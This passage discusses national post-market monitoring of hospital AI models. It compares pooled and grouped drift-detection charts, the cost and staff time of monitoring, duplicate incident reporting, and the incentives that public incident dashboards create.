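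Pooling the hospitals' data works only if the drift affects all of them. If the miss rate doubles at one of the 20 hospitals, the pooled rate rises from 10% to 10.5%. This chart's score tends to rise only when the rate is above about 14.5%, so it would probably never detect the problem. A national monitor would have to compare groups that are likely to drift together, such as hospitals with the same scanner software. If five of the 20 hospitals received an update, a separate chart for those five would take about nine weeks to detect the resulting drift.

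Comparing hospitals also makes causes easier to find, as it did in Scotland, where hospitals' scanners were updated at different times. An independent body has less reason than a manufacturer to choose a lenient threshold or delay reporting problems.

Cost is the main objection. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the growing burden of surveillance could keep new companies out and concentrate the market. This is plausible, because much of the cost of a monitoring system is the same whether a company has five customers or 500. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a telehealth industry group wants manufacturers to be accountable for their products but also supports change control plans, which would spare manufacturers repeated submissions.

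Hospitals worry about the staff time monitoring takes. Mayo's routine checks on Control Tower took roughly 9 to 17 hours a year. If each of the 731 hospitals using Epic's second sepsis model spent as long checking it, they would spend a total of 6,600 to 12,400 hours a year, partly looking for the same faults. A shared service could save some of that time but not all of it, because most of the problems Mayo found were in its own databases and servers, and a national monitor would not have detected them until the data stopped arriving.

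Duplicate reporting is easier to reduce than cost. A hospital may already report an incident to the manufacturer, its own safety team and the regulator, and ECRI now asks for a report too. One shared form with the model version, the scanner software and the date would give all four what they need to investigate. The hospital's computer system would have to supply the number of patients the model had assessed, because staff who report a single error are unlikely to know it.

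Public dashboards could also discourage reporting. If they rank products by the number of incidents, the company that looks hardest for errors will appear to have the worst product. Publishing error rates would be fairer, but only if every hospital confirmed outcomes the same way. Otherwise, as Kelly and colleagues' mammography results suggest, a hospital with thorough follow-up could look much worse than one that stopped checking after the first appointment.
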